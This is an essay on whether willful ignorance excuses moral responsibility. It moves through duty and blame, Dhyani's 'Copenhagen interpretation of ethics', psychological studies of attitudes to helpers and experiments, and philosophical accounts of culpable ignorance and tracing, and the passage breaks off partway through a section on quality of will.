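# Responsibility for unsolved problems and the ethics of willful ignorance about future risks

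## What is the argument that ignorance does not remove responsibility?

Willful ignorance is the choice not to learn something that one could learn and suspects may matter. Philosophers, judges and psychologists have all asked whether people who make that choice escape responsibility for what they failed to learn, and a common answer is that they do not. Some people add a stronger claim, that anyone who takes responsibility for an unsolved problem must engage with it by thinking about it, looking into it or working on it. People often make the two claims together, though they need different defences.

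An electrician inspects the wiring in a landlord's block of flats and posts him a report. The landlord has noticed the lights flickering on the stairs and guesses that the report recommends rewiring, which he knows would cost him most of a year's rent. He puts the envelope in a drawer, unopened. Months later, a fire starts behind a wall and burns a tenant. The landlord says, truthfully, that he did not know the wiring was dangerous.

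Many people would find this defence weak. Explaining what is wrong with it takes some care, because "responsible" has several meanings here and the defence applies differently to each.

### Duty, blame and cause

The wiring was responsible for the fire in the way that a faulty gasket is responsible for a car breaking down. This is causal responsibility, which implies no blame, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*. The person who did most to cause the fire may be a builder who installed poor cable thirty years ago for a previous owner, rather than the landlord, who never touched the wiring.

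Blameworthiness, which philosophers also call backward-looking responsibility, is deserving blame for something done or left undone. This is what the tenant accuses the landlord of after the fire. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help bring about or prevent some future state of affairs. Before the fire, the landlord had a duty to make sure the flats were safe to sleep in, and he would have had it even if no fire had ever happened.

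In one example, John slips in a shop and breaks a vase that belongs to Jane. He caused the damage but is not to blame, since he could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the shop. Yet people usually think he owes Jane something for the vase, which is a forward-looking duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that blame and a duty to make amends may need separate justifications.

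People ordinarily come to deserve blame by failing in a duty. *Taking responsibility responsibly* (Erck, 2023) reports that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum sees almost no contrast between duty and blame, because giving someone a duty to work against a social ill in effect says that others could rightly blame them for not doing so. Erck separates the two by the kind of causal story each requires. Blaming someone requires an account of who did what. Saying what someone ought to do next requires a diagnosis of what keeps the problem going and where a person could interrupt it. The tenant's lawyer needs the first kind of story to establish who put the report in the drawer, and the electrician needs the second to find which cable is overheating.

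A simpler reason to separate duty from blame, and the one the argument below depends on, is that a person can fail in a duty and have a good excuse. If the report had been lost in the post and the lights had never flickered, the landlord's flats would have been just as unsafe and he would have had the same duty to make them safe, but few people would blame him.

Forward-looking duties arise on several grounds. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) uses a list from the political philosopher David Miller, on which someone may have a duty to put a bad situation right because they caused it, are to blame for it, are able to help, benefit from it, or share some tie with the person who suffers. Holding a role, such as captain, parent or landlord, can be a further ground. Collins gives the example of a mountaineering team in which one climber is injured and needs help getting down. If the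 injury is serious, the strongest climber should perhaps go with him, in case he needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend might be the better choice, and if a teammate caused the injury, she may owe him the help as recompense.

Collins treats each ground as a source of reasons, which create a duty only when they are strong enough. If the teammate who caused the injury is also the climber's sister and an excellent mountaineer, three sources apply to her, and together they may create a duty even if each is weak. Collins also suggests that a person who is to blame may have to bear a greater burden than one who is merely able to help. The landlord did not lay the cable, but he holds the role, takes the rent and can pay an electrician. A passer-by who smells burning on the stairs has only the ability to help. She should ring the fire brigade, but nobody would expect her to pay for the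 rewiring.

### Ignorance, engagement and unsolved problems

Philosophers traditionally defined ignorance as a lack of knowledge. Many who now write on blame define it as a lack of true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) retells a case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen that shows why they changed the definition. Dorfman kills his wife by putting arsenic in her tea. He correctly believed it was poison, but he had bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He therefore had no good grounds for this belief and, strictly speaking, did not know it was poison. His lack of knowledge does nothing to excuse him.

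The landlord is ignorant on either definition. He suspects that the wiring is dangerous but has not made up his mind, and this suspicion makes his ignorance willful. Culpable ignorance is a wider category that includes any ignorance a person is to blame for. If the landlord had meant to read the report but lost it, his carelessness might well make him culpably ignorant, but he would not have chosen his ignorance.

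People use "engagement" for at least three things. A person attends to a problem when they keep it in mind as something that bears on what they should do, inquires into it when they seek information about it, and works on it when they do something meant to solve or reduce it. The landlord attends to the wiring if he lets the flickering lights trouble him, inquires if he opens the envelope with the report in it or rings the electrician, and works on the problem if he has the building rewired. Each step usually asks more of him than the one before, but he could skip one, for example by ordering a complete rewiring without reading the report. He could also read such a report every spring without ever paying for any repairs.

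His problem is in one respect easy, because electricians know how to replace bad cable and everybody knows whose job it is to call them. An unsolved problem has no known solution, and often nobody has the job of finding one.

Erck takes up three cases from the philosopher Virginia Held, who examined what people can owe when the remedy is unclear. In the first, an adult watches for five minutes while a two-year-old slashes an infant with a razor blade. Any reasonable person could see what to do, so the adult is responsible for not doing it. In the second, a man goes into convulsions in a railway carriage. A doctor has left her bag on the seat with a medicine in it that would save him, but the other passengers cannot be expected to know that, so they are not responsible for his death. In the third, a man lies bleeding under a collapsed building while three bystanders argue about which beam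 to move first, until he dies. It was not obvious which beam to move, but Held thinks the bystanders may still be accountable because they never settled on a way of deciding.

Erck objects that Held allows only for remedies that are obvious and remedies so obscure that one might as well pick at random. Most large social problems fall between these extremes. No reasonable person can see the answer immediately, but investigation would improve the choice. The unsolved problems at issue here are mostly of this kind, so ignorance is normal at the start, but people can reduce it with effort.

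Another difficulty is that solving a problem may be nobody's job. Miller describes a teacher who finds her classroom wrecked and doesn't know who did it. She can still get it tidied by directing the whole class to do it or by drawing lots. For many unsolved problems, nobody has the teacher's authority to assign the work. There may also be nobody whose part in causing the problem can be traced, which leaves the ability to help as the main ground for a duty. Even that ground is uncertain because, as Erck points out against Miller, one cannot say who is able to remedy a problem without some idea of what produces it.

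### The argument in five steps

The steps below are a reconstruction. They put together claims that writers on the subject often defend separately.

1. A threat to others gives those who could help a reason to help, whether or not they know of the threat.
2. Ignorance excuses a person only if it is blameless.
3. Ignorance that a person chose in order to avoid a burden is not blameless.
4. So staying ignorant does not remove responsibility.
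5. So taking responsibility for a problem requires engaging with it.

Step 1 concerns forward-looking responsibility. On this view, the bad wiring gave the landlord a reason to act from the day it became dangerous, before the electrician came or the lights flickered. A reason is weaker than a duty, and it becomes a duty only if its grounds are strong enough, as in Collins's account.

Steps 2 and 3 concern blame. Most philosophers accept an epistemic condition on blame, which requires that a person knew, or could with reasonable effort have known, what was at stake. They disagree about exactly when ignorance excuses, but most accept that culpable ignorance does not excuse completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Holly Smith and W. D. Ross as doubters. It illustrates the common view with a fitness centre employee who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and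 starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. Suppose that his employer had given him a booklet explaining the equipment and that he threw it away unread. Smith calls this a benighting act, an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant. If the employee deserves blame for throwing the booklet away, he may deserve it for the broken arm too, even though he had no idea what the button did. Philosophers call this way of explaining the later blame by the earlier "tracing".

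The man at the fitness centre may just have been lazy, but step 3 covers only people who, like the landlord, stay ignorant because they expect knowledge to leave them worse off.

Step 4 draws on both halves of the argument. If step 1 is right, the landlord's reason to make the flats safe never depended on his knowing that they were unsafe, so his ignorance could not remove it. If steps 2 and 3 are right, he cannot use his ignorance as an excuse for having done nothing. "Responsibility" in step 4 therefore covers both having a duty and being to blame for failing in it, and someone could accept one and reject the other. For example, a person who accepts step 1 but rejects step 2 might conclude that the landlord had a duty all along but that his ignorance gives him some excuse for failing in it. The claim about blame applies only to people who chose their ignorance to avoid a burden, not to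 someone who never heard of the problem and had no cause to suspect it.

### From responsibility to engagement

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, because showing that a responsibility survives a person's ignorance does not show what would discharge it. A man who burns a bill without opening it still owes the money, but he has no further obligation to study the bill. If his sister pays it, the debt is gone, even if he never gave it a thought.

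Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, makes the gap easier to see by distinguishing "duty" from "responsibility", which many writers, including Collins, use as synonyms. For Goodin, as the blog post *Moral Responsibilities and Duties* explains, a duty requires a particular action by a particular person, whereas a responsibility requires a result, which other people can often produce. A ship's captain is responsible for keeping the ship clear of icebergs but may have his first officer steer. Similarly, the landlord could engage a managing agent to read the reports and hire the electricians. His tenants would be safe even though he did none of the work and hardly any of the inquiring. But he would still have to supervise the agent, just as the captain must make sure the officer steers properly.

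Supervision gives some support to attending, the first grade of engagement. An owner who never thinks about his building will not notice that the agent has stopped answering letters. But this is a reason for people to monitor a responsibility they already have. An argument that people in general should attend to a particular threat would have to show why it deserves their attention ahead of the many others they also have reason to help with.

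Erck argues that anyone who accepts a duty to remedy an injustice also accepts a duty to make a reasonable effort to understand its causes and weigh rival explanations of it. Otherwise they may end up like Don Quixote, who sets out to right wrongs and cracks an innocent man's skull. This is a good reason to inquire before acting, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a person who doesn't plan to act must inquire. That claim needs a further premise, such as that the person can get the information with reasonable effort and that it could change what they ought to do. The landlord easily meets this condition, since the report is in his drawer.

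A duty to work on a problem needs the most justification. The reasons for it must be strong enough to justify the burden, and the person must be able to do something that would help, which may not be possible if the problem is unsolved. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that people should organise against structural injustice, meaning harm that arises from ordinary, accepted practices and has no single wrongdoer. She admitted that the knowledge needed to repair it is often missing. Goodin and Christian Barry replied, in Erck's account, that she was then inviting people on a quest that would quite probably be quixotic.

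Inquiring into a problem is different from working on it, though the line blurs when no solution exists, because much of the work is then looking for one. To inquire, in the sense used here, is to find out whether a threat is real, how bad it is and whether one could do anything about it. The landlord has done that once he has read the report and spoken to the electrician. An engineer who spends ten years designing a cable that cannot overheat is working on the problem, even if much of her time goes on research. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "heroic responsibility", on which a person answers for an outcome whatever their role and can plead no excuse, might require ten years of such work. Step 4 alone does not require even that the landlord open the envelope, provided he has made sure that somebody competent is dealing with the wiring.

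## Does noticing a problem make it yours?

The landlord who left the electrician's report in a drawer may have felt that the wiring would become his problem only when he read about it. That would contradict Step 1 of the argument, which is that the danger alone gave him a reason to act. But many people seem to feel the same way, and if they are right, staying ignorant is a good way to avoid responsibility.

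In *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), the blogger Jai Dhyani named the feeling that noticing a problem makes it yours. In the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, as he describes it, a particle can spin clockwise and anticlockwise at once until somebody observes it, and then it spins only one way. In the ethical version, observing a problem makes it the observer's fault. Other people may then blame even observers who have made things slightly better, at the very least for not doing more, and will think them monsters if they also gained from getting involved. Dhyani rejects this belief but suspects that many people hold it without ever putting it into words.

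### Dhyani's cases

In 2010, New York City chose at random which homeless applicants to admit to a programme called Homebase, and tracked applicants it had turned away to compare them with those it admitted. Dhyani says that the programme was already helping as many people as it could, so nobody lost a place because of the study. Scott Stringer, the Manhattan borough president, demanded that the city stop the experiment immediately and accused it of "making guinea pigs out of its most vulnerable".

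Two years later, during the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, the company BBH Labs gave Wi-Fi hotspots to thirteen homeless volunteers. The volunteers offered festival-goers a connection in exchange for donations, which they kept, and the company also paid them $20 a day. A *Wired* writer compared the scheme to something from a dystopian satire. Dhyani points out that almost nobody else in the world did anything for Austin's homeless that day, and no magazine criticized them for doing nothing.

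The third case comes from Detroit, where a crackdown on unpaid water bills that began in 2014 left thousands of poor residents at risk of losing their water. The animal-rights group PETA offered to pay the bill of any family that went vegan for thirty days, and to give them a basket of vegan food. A family could refuse the offer and be no worse off than before, but critics still called PETA "the worst".

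Dhyani's cases are good evidence that helpers sometimes attract criticism that bystanders escape, but weaker evidence of why. He quotes people who were angry enough to complain, which doesn't show how many others heard about the hotspots and thought they were a decent idea. Each helper also did something that a critic might dislike for its own sake. The city assigned places by lottery, the company used homeless people as equipment for the festival, and PETA attached a condition to its money.

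### Why it would pay not to look

Suppose a small charity hears a rumour of lead paint in a school. A test is cheap, but stripping all ten classrooms would cost £50,000 and the charity has £5,000. If it finds lead and strips one classroom, parents who believe that noticing a problem makes it yours will blame it for the other nine. If it finds lead and does nothing, they will blame it for all ten. If it never tests, they will not blame it. The charity can therefore best avoid blame by ignoring the rumour, but then the children in one classroom go on breathing lead dust that it could have removed.

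Most help is partial, so the belief that partial helpers deserve blame gives nearly everyone a reason to avoid learning about problems as well as acting on them. Dhyani thinks this may be why people are uncomfortable talking about suffering they could relieve, since under that belief, facing its full extent would make it their fault.

This is a weak defence of ignorance because it concerns only what other people would do to the charity, and the paint contains lead whether or not anybody tests it.

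### The child in the pond

Dhyani illustrates the point with a thought experiment from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which the blog post *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics and the Exploitation Problem* quotes. A man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Singer says he ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little beside a child's death. Singer then argues that people ought to prevent bad things anywhere in the world when they can do so with little sacrifice. In the version that Dhyani borrows, $5 would buy a vaccine that saves the life of a child far away, but most people spend the money on another drink. Dhyani's explanation is that they have noticed the drowning child but not the distant one.

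The man in Singer's pond story sees the child, so the story alone does not show that a reason to help exists before anyone notices the need. We can add a second walker, who passes the same pond a minute earlier with headphones on and her eyes on the path. The child is already in the water, the pond is just as shallow, and her clothes are worth no more than the man's. Singer's reasons for wading in all apply to her too, but she can't act on them because she doesn't know the child is there.

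If she hears about the child that evening, she will probably agree with this and wish she had looked up. It would be odd for her to feel relieved that she had avoided an obligation.

The way people check for trouble also makes more sense if the reason to help exists before they notice the problem. Somebody who hears a splash behind a hedge turns round to find out whether anyone needs help. If her reason to help a child in the water began only when she saw the child, she would create a burden for herself by turning round, and would do better to walk on. People who turn round evidently think that what is behind the hedge matters before they see it.

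This leaves open how strong the reason to help is. Singer thinks it is strong enough to require most people in rich countries to give away much of what they earn, though many people who find his argument persuasive, including the author of the blog post, do not live by it. Step 1 requires only that the distant child's illness gives people who could help some reason to do so. On that view, millions of strangers had a slight reason to help with Detroit's water bills, but almost none had a duty to.

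### What can be said for the belief

People who lean towards the Copenhagen belief have some reason to, because what a person should do depends on what she knows. A doctor should prescribe penicillin for an infection if nothing suggests the patient is allergic, and should stop if a test reveals an allergy. Philosophers accept an epistemic condition on blame for much the same reason, and this condition helps excuse the walker in headphones.

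But this explains only why people blame those who never noticed less, not why they blame someone who notices and helps a little more than someone who notices and does nothing. The *Wired* writer and the readers who shared his distaste also knew about homelessness in Austin. If knowledge made the difference, they would have had to answer for the thirteen volunteers as much as BBH Labs did.

A better defence is that getting involved can create new duties. A swimmer who starts towing somebody to shore may not let go halfway, particularly if other people stayed on the beach because she had gone in. *Ethics at a distance*, another blog post that discusses Dhyani's essay, gives a stranger example. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl collected stories of people who asked for presents from Europeans who had saved their lives. One man who was rescued from drowning wanted nice clothes, and another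 who was nursed back to health after a tiger mauled him demanded a knife. Lévy-Bruhl took the stories as proof that "natives" reasoned by a different logic. The post suggests the more ordinary explanation that where no state keeps the peace, people deal mainly with relatives and neighbours, who are expected to share. On this account, the European stopped being a stranger when he saved the man's life, and he was expected to share because he was much richer.

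Duties of this kind are real, and they fit the list of grounds that Collins takes from Miller, which includes a tie to the person in need. But they arise from what the helper did, which limits what they require. The swimmer must finish the tow, but she is not responsible for everyone else in the sea. BBH Labs owed its volunteers their $20 and decent treatment while they worked, but the arrangement did not make the company responsible for housing them, let alone for homelessness in Texas. And the fact that involvement adds a duty does not show that the people who stayed away had no reason to help.

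### Helping for profit

Some critics of BBH Labs and PETA would say they object to exploitation, which can be wrong even when both sides benefit. The post on the exploitation problem imagines a stranger, George, who will go blind without surgery that costs $1,000. Most people think nobody is obliged to give him the money. A factory owner offers him a job with long, dull hours in bad conditions for $10 a day, enough to pay for the surgery after a hundred days. George wants the job, but most people think the owner would be wrong to exploit him.

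The philosopher Joe Horton, whom the post quotes, points out that these two judgements are hard to reconcile. If the owner may leave George alone but may not exploit him, the owner ought to let him go blind rather than hire him, even though George would much rather have the job. The post judges actions by their results and concludes that the exploitation is the lesser evil.

One can take the complaint about exploitation more seriously than that. Suppose George's work earns the factory $60 a day before wages. At $10 a day, the owner keeps $50. At $30, George could pay for his surgery in thirty-four days and the owner would still make $30 a day. A critic has a good case for telling the owner to pay $30, but sending George away does nothing to improve his terms. The critic also has to decide how to judge a neighbour who knows about George's eyes, has $1,000 to spare and offers nothing. Singer's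 followers can easily answer that the neighbour does wrong too. Anyone who thinks the neighbour blameless still has to explain why he is less to blame than the owner, so Horton's puzzle remains.

Either way, the wrong comes from the terms of the deal and has little to do with noticing. An owner who lent George the $1,000 without interest would have noticed him just as clearly and exploited nobody. So the objection has to be tested case by case. It has some force against PETA, which used the threat of losing water to change what families ate, but hardly any against Homebase, where the city took only information from the control group.

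A reader who commented on Dhyani's essay worried instead that firms profiting from cheap homeless labour might lobby for policies that keep people homeless. Another reply was that doctors profit from illness in the same way, and nobody suspects them of spreading it. The comparison works for doctors, but commenters also brought up private prisons, whose owners do stand to gain from longer sentences. If a firm has both the motive and the influence to prolong a problem, there is good reason to watch what it does, and sometimes to forbid the trade.

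### Do people really blame helpers more?

Psychologists have tested parts of Dhyani's description. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, asked 162 adults about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, others that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, participants rated the man at the shelter 4.75 and the man at the coffee shop 5.62. Another group read both stories and rated the two men about equally, though they recognised that the work at the shelter did more good.

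A second experiment measured the attitude in dollars. Participants imagined running a charity and choosing between a fundraiser who charged a flat $10,000 and another, Daniel P., whose cut grew with the amount he raised. On average, they let their charity forgo about $173,000 before they would hire Daniel. Participants who imagined running a company seeking money from investors let it forgo about $59,000. Newman and Cain modelled Daniel on Daniel Pallotta, whose business raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. It collapsed after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. By his own account, one annual event then went from raising $71 million to $11 million.

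A third experiment, with 145 people, points to a cause for these findings. In its story, a business owner who wants more customers either gives millions to charity or spends the same sum on advertising. The donor scored 5.70 and the advertiser 6.34, a gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the story added that the owner could have spent the money the other way, the order reversed, with 6.53 for the donor and 5.49 for the advertiser. People seem to compare a self-interested donor with a selfless one and judge him unfavorably, but they don't think to compare an advertiser with a donor until they are reminded that he could have donated.

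This only partly supports Dhyani, because the people in these stories who did no good were pursuing their own ends in unrelated business, and none of them had noticed a problem and ignored it. The effect was also less consistent with a real company. In a fourth experiment, 206 people rated the clothing firm Gap, which had pledged half its profits on certain products to fighting disease. Drawing attention to the half that Gap kept lowered its morality score from 7.12 to 5.93, but people who had heard nothing about the pledge gave it 5.86. However, they liked the firm slightly more than people who knew about both the donation and the profit.

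A larger body of research examines objections like Stringer's. In a piece that Meyer (2015) introduces, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested policy on everyone by intuition. She called the tendency to see the experiment as less ethical the "A/B illusion", after the practice of giving some people version A and others version B. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) then looked for this illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*.

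In the opening study, a hospital director wants to cut deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that he had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, others that he put them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Yet every patient in the experiment got a measure that other participants found acceptable when he used it for everyone.

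Meyer and colleagues also asked participants about a walk-in clinic where patients already get one of two approved drugs depending on which doctor happens to be free. The objection to a formal experiment shrank by about 30 per cent but did not disappear, although a repeat with participants from another survey platform found a much smaller effect. Across four of the experiments, 24 per cent of people who judged a trial complained of experimenting on patients, some using Stringer's word, "guinea pigs". Only one of the 791 people who judged an untested policy made a similar complaint, though the patients ran the same risks. Healthcare professionals showed the same pattern.

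Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If a trial gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts, and 30 per cent cannot eat dairy while a different 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts, then 60 per cent will object to the trial even if nobody minds experiments as such. So one should compare each person's rating of the trial with their rating of whichever option they like less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one thing, so the critics estimated the missing ratings by statistically pairing participants. Across seven of the nine scenarios combined, the trials scored 3.48 and the less acceptable option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

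Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn objected to the other two scenarios for a different reason. The hospital director in the experimental version knows of two life-saving measures and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason, which doesn't happen in the other versions. Their own research, *Critical Condition* (2020), had found across six studies that people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted every policy it tested.

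Meyer's group responded with *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), in which 1,955 people each judged both policies and the trial in one of five scenarios. In every scenario except self-driving cars, the trial scored below even the policy that each person liked less. In the genetic testing company scenario, the trial scored 3.17 and the less-liked policy 3.65. About a quarter of all participants objected to a trial while objecting to neither policy in it. This answers the point about desserts, since someone who can eat both dairy and peanuts has no such reason to refuse, but it does not remove every worry about what the story of the hospital director implies.

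It remains unclear how common the reaction is outside these scenarios. In the same studies, 44 per cent ranked the trial worst of the three options, but 37 per cent ranked it best. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, who changed the wording and recruited people in several Western countries. They found the aversion only when they repeated one of the original studies exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mazar's team had changed too many things at once to tell which mattered, and that some of the team's measures had shown the aversion.

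The research on trials is also of limited use for Dhyani's argument, because the director who puts up posters everywhere and the director who runs a trial are both helping, so neither is the bystander in his essay. The finding fits Homebase only in part, since the people in New York's control group got no place in the programme. Still, it suggests that some people hold a decision-maker to a higher standard when he admits that he does not know what works, and penalising that admission is unfortunate if the problem is unsolved.

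### What noticing changes

The man who saw the child in the pond and walked on is the only one of the two walkers who is plainly to blame. One of Dhyani's readers argued that ignoring a drowning child shows callousness and cowardice, whereas keeping $5 that could have gone to charity shows very little about a person's character. This may well be why most people judge the two choices so differently. But the distant child needs the vaccine as badly as the drowning child needs rescue, whatever each choice reveals about character.

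Noticing a problem can remove an excuse for not acting, and it can make possible an action that nobody could have expected before. It can also lead to involvement, which brings its own duties. But the reason to help was already there, so the charity that never tests the paint protects its reputation without weakening the children's claim on its £5,000.

Whether the walker in headphones is also to blame depends on why she missed the child. If she always listens to music on her way to work, few people would blame her. They would think differently if she had heard a splash and turned up the volume.

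## When does not knowing excuse someone?

Suppose two people walk past a drowning child without knowing it. One hears a splash and turns up her music, while the other hears nothing. Most people would excuse only the second. Step 2 of the argument, that ignorance excuses a person only if it is blameless, would explain why, but it doesn't specify what makes ignorance blameless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person may have to be aware of to meet the epistemic condition on blame: what they are doing, what makes it wrong, what may come of it, and what they could do instead. The landlord who put the electrician's report in a drawer knew that he was leaving it unread and that he could open it. But he had no firm belief about the consequences, and philosophers disagree about how detailed such a belief has to be. Some would blame him for the tenant's burns only if he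 had thought of a fire. Others think it is enough if he realised that somebody might get hurt, whether by fire, electric shock or a fall on dark stairs.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The philosopher Rik Peels classifies ignorance by a person's attitude to the truth they don't know. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) sets out his definitions. A person is disbelievingly ignorant of a truth if they think it is false, suspendingly ignorant if they have not made up their mind about it, and deeply ignorant if they have never considered it. Peels holds that disbelieving and deep ignorance can excuse a person fully, while suspending ignorance excuses only in part.

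Peels gives the example of a father who hands his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. The father has no reason to suspect anything, so he is not to blame at all. In a second version, he has heard on the news that somebody is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. He remembers that his family often leaves half-eaten bars in the desk, and gives it to her anyway. Peels thinks he is now to blame, though less than if he had known about the poison.

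Kubyshkina and colleagues turn this into a logic. They write *Ip* for "the person is excusably ignorant that *p*". *Ip* holds when *p* is true but is not true in any other situation the person regards as possible. In each of those situations, a statement can be true, false or neither. If the father is sure the chocolate is safe, "the chocolate is poisoned" is false in every situation he regards as possible. If he has never thought about poison, it is neither true nor false in any of them. He is excusably ignorant either way. After the news report, the statement is true in at least one situation he regards as possible, so he loses his full excuse even though he still doesn't know that the chocolate is poisoned.

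The landlord suspected that the wiring was bad, so he is in the same position as the father who had heard the news. On Peels's account, the landlord has at most a partial excuse.

Peels also lists the things a person may be ignorant of: that they have an obligation, that they are able to meet it, how to meet it, or what will happen if they do not. With an unsolved problem, people usually do not know how to meet whatever obligation they have. Two people might each be able to help with such a problem in a way that neither has discovered. One is convinced that nothing would help, while the other has wondered whether something might but has not looked further. On Peels's account, only the first can have a full excuse. It seems odd that a dogmatic pessimist should have a better excuse than an honest doubter, and odder still if he became a pessimist by refusing to listen to anyone who disagreed.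 To judge whether he is excused, we have to ask how he came to be ignorant.

### Tracing blame to an earlier act

Holly Smith asked this question in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know that the treatment is dangerous, because he has not read an article about it in his medical journal. Smith calls an earlier failure like this, which leaves a person ignorant, a "benighting act". The doctor is doing what he thinks is best for the baby, so if he is to blame for the injury, it must be because he was to blame for not reading the journal.

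People are not always to blame for failing to find something out. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a walker called Ed who strays onto private land where the owner has put up no signs. Ed could have looked up the boundary at the municipal office before he set out, but nobody expects walkers to do that. Rosen then supposes that Ed has a map of the property lines in his backpack. Ed could learn the truth in seconds, but he has no reason to think the map is there, so he is still not to blame. According to Rosen, blame depends on what a person has a duty to know. That can be much less than they could easily have learned, or much more, as when people entrust an expert with a high-stakes decision.

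Most philosophers who accept tracing add that the person must have been able to foresee the harm. In *The Epistemic Condition*, Daniel Miller imagines a bookkeeper, Tamias, whose work for a shipping company helps to hide human trafficking. Tamias notices suspicious entries in his spreadsheets and wonders whether the company is smuggling something, but he pushes the thought out of his mind. He would never have imagined anything as terrible as trafficking. Still, he could have foreseen that he might end up helping to conceal some crime, and many philosophers think that this is enough to meet the requirement.

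Smith doubts whether blame for the later act follows. Suppose two doctors leave the same journal unread, but only one ever has to treat a premature baby. They are equally careless, and neither means any harm afterwards. We might blame them equally for not reading the journal and put the baby's injury down to bad luck. The landlord would still deserve blame for leaving the report unopened, and his reason was worse than that of a doctor who was merely behind with his reading.

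### The sceptical argument

Tracing can also lead to the conclusion that hardly anybody is to blame for anything. Rosen gives the example of a surgeon who orders type B blood for a type A patient because she did not double-check his chart, even though standard practice requires it. Rudy examines the case in detail in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*.

If she is to blame for the transfusion, she must be to blame for not knowing his blood type, and so for not checking the chart. But she probably forgot to check it rather than deciding not to. To blame her for forgetting, we would need to find an earlier fault, such as not asking a colleague to remind her, and she probably forgot to do that too.

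Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have both defended a general version of this argument:

1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. Nobody can choose their beliefs directly, so a person is to blame for being ignorant only if an earlier blameworthy act or omission of theirs led to the ignorance.
3. If they did not know that the earlier act was wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too, and the same questions arise again.
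4. So all blame must go back to a knowing wrong, which a person commits while consciously believing that they ought, all things considered, to do something else.
5. Knowing wrongs are rare, so blameworthiness is rare too.

Zimmerman defends the last step as it stands. Rosen's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that we can hardly ever tell whether someone has knowingly done wrong. A man who believes he shouldn't lie to his partner may persuade himself, just before he speaks, that this lie is too small to matter, so that he no longer believes he is doing wrong. Other people cannot easily tell him apart from a man who lies while still believing he shouldn't, and he may not be sure himself whether he still believed it.

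Even the landlord, who seems the most likely to have knowingly done wrong, may have told himself that the report could wait until the new year. If so, he may never have believed that waiting was wrong, and the sceptic would say that he is not to blame for the fire. Step 3 of the main argument, that ignorance chosen to avoid a burden is not blameless, would then fail for anyone who convinced himself with such excuses.

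Rosen applies the argument to ignorance of morality as well as ignorance of fact. He describes an American father in 1952 who saves money to send his sons to college but saves nothing for his daughters. The father knows all the facts but takes it for granted, like everyone he respects, that girls have no claim to the same help. Rosen thinks the father treats his daughters unfairly but is not to blame, because it would have taken extraordinary moral insight to see this at the time. The father should still apologise when they reproach him later.

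Rosen goes further with the example of Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two small children into the gutter and takes their cab. She knows she has no right to it and doesn't care. Rosen suggests that she too is ignorant, because she is mistaken about how much other people's interests matter. If he is right, nearly everyone who does wrong does so in ignorance. He admits that this is "highly tendentious", and most people would say they blame Bonnie precisely because she gives other people's interests so little weight.

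The easiest way to resist the sceptic is to say that blame requires less than a conscious belief that one is doing wrong. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that it can be enough to realise that one may well be doing wrong. Willfully ignorant people often meet this standard, because they suspect there is something to find out. The landlord meets it if he realised that leaving the report unread might endanger his tenants, whatever he told himself about the new year. But the surgeon never thought about the chart, so anyone who wants to blame her has to reject more of the sceptic's argument.

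### Is indifference enough for blame?

Nomy Arpaly and Elizabeth Harman think blame depends on how much a person cares about others, which philosophers call the quality of their will. On this view, someone whose wrongdoing shows too little concern for the people it affects is to blame for it, even if they never believed they were doing wrong.

This view explains why we blame people like the business executive in one of Daniel Miller's examples, who crushes her rivals by deception and force and brushes off anyone who objects. She may never have knowingly done wrong, since she sees nothing wrong with how she does business, but her contempt for her rivals is obvious. It can also explain why some people are more to blame than others. Suppose two doctors neglect to check a patient's chart. One realises the patient might die, while the other thinks a rash is the worst that could happen. Both are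 careless, but the doctor who was willing to risk a death showed less concern for the patient.

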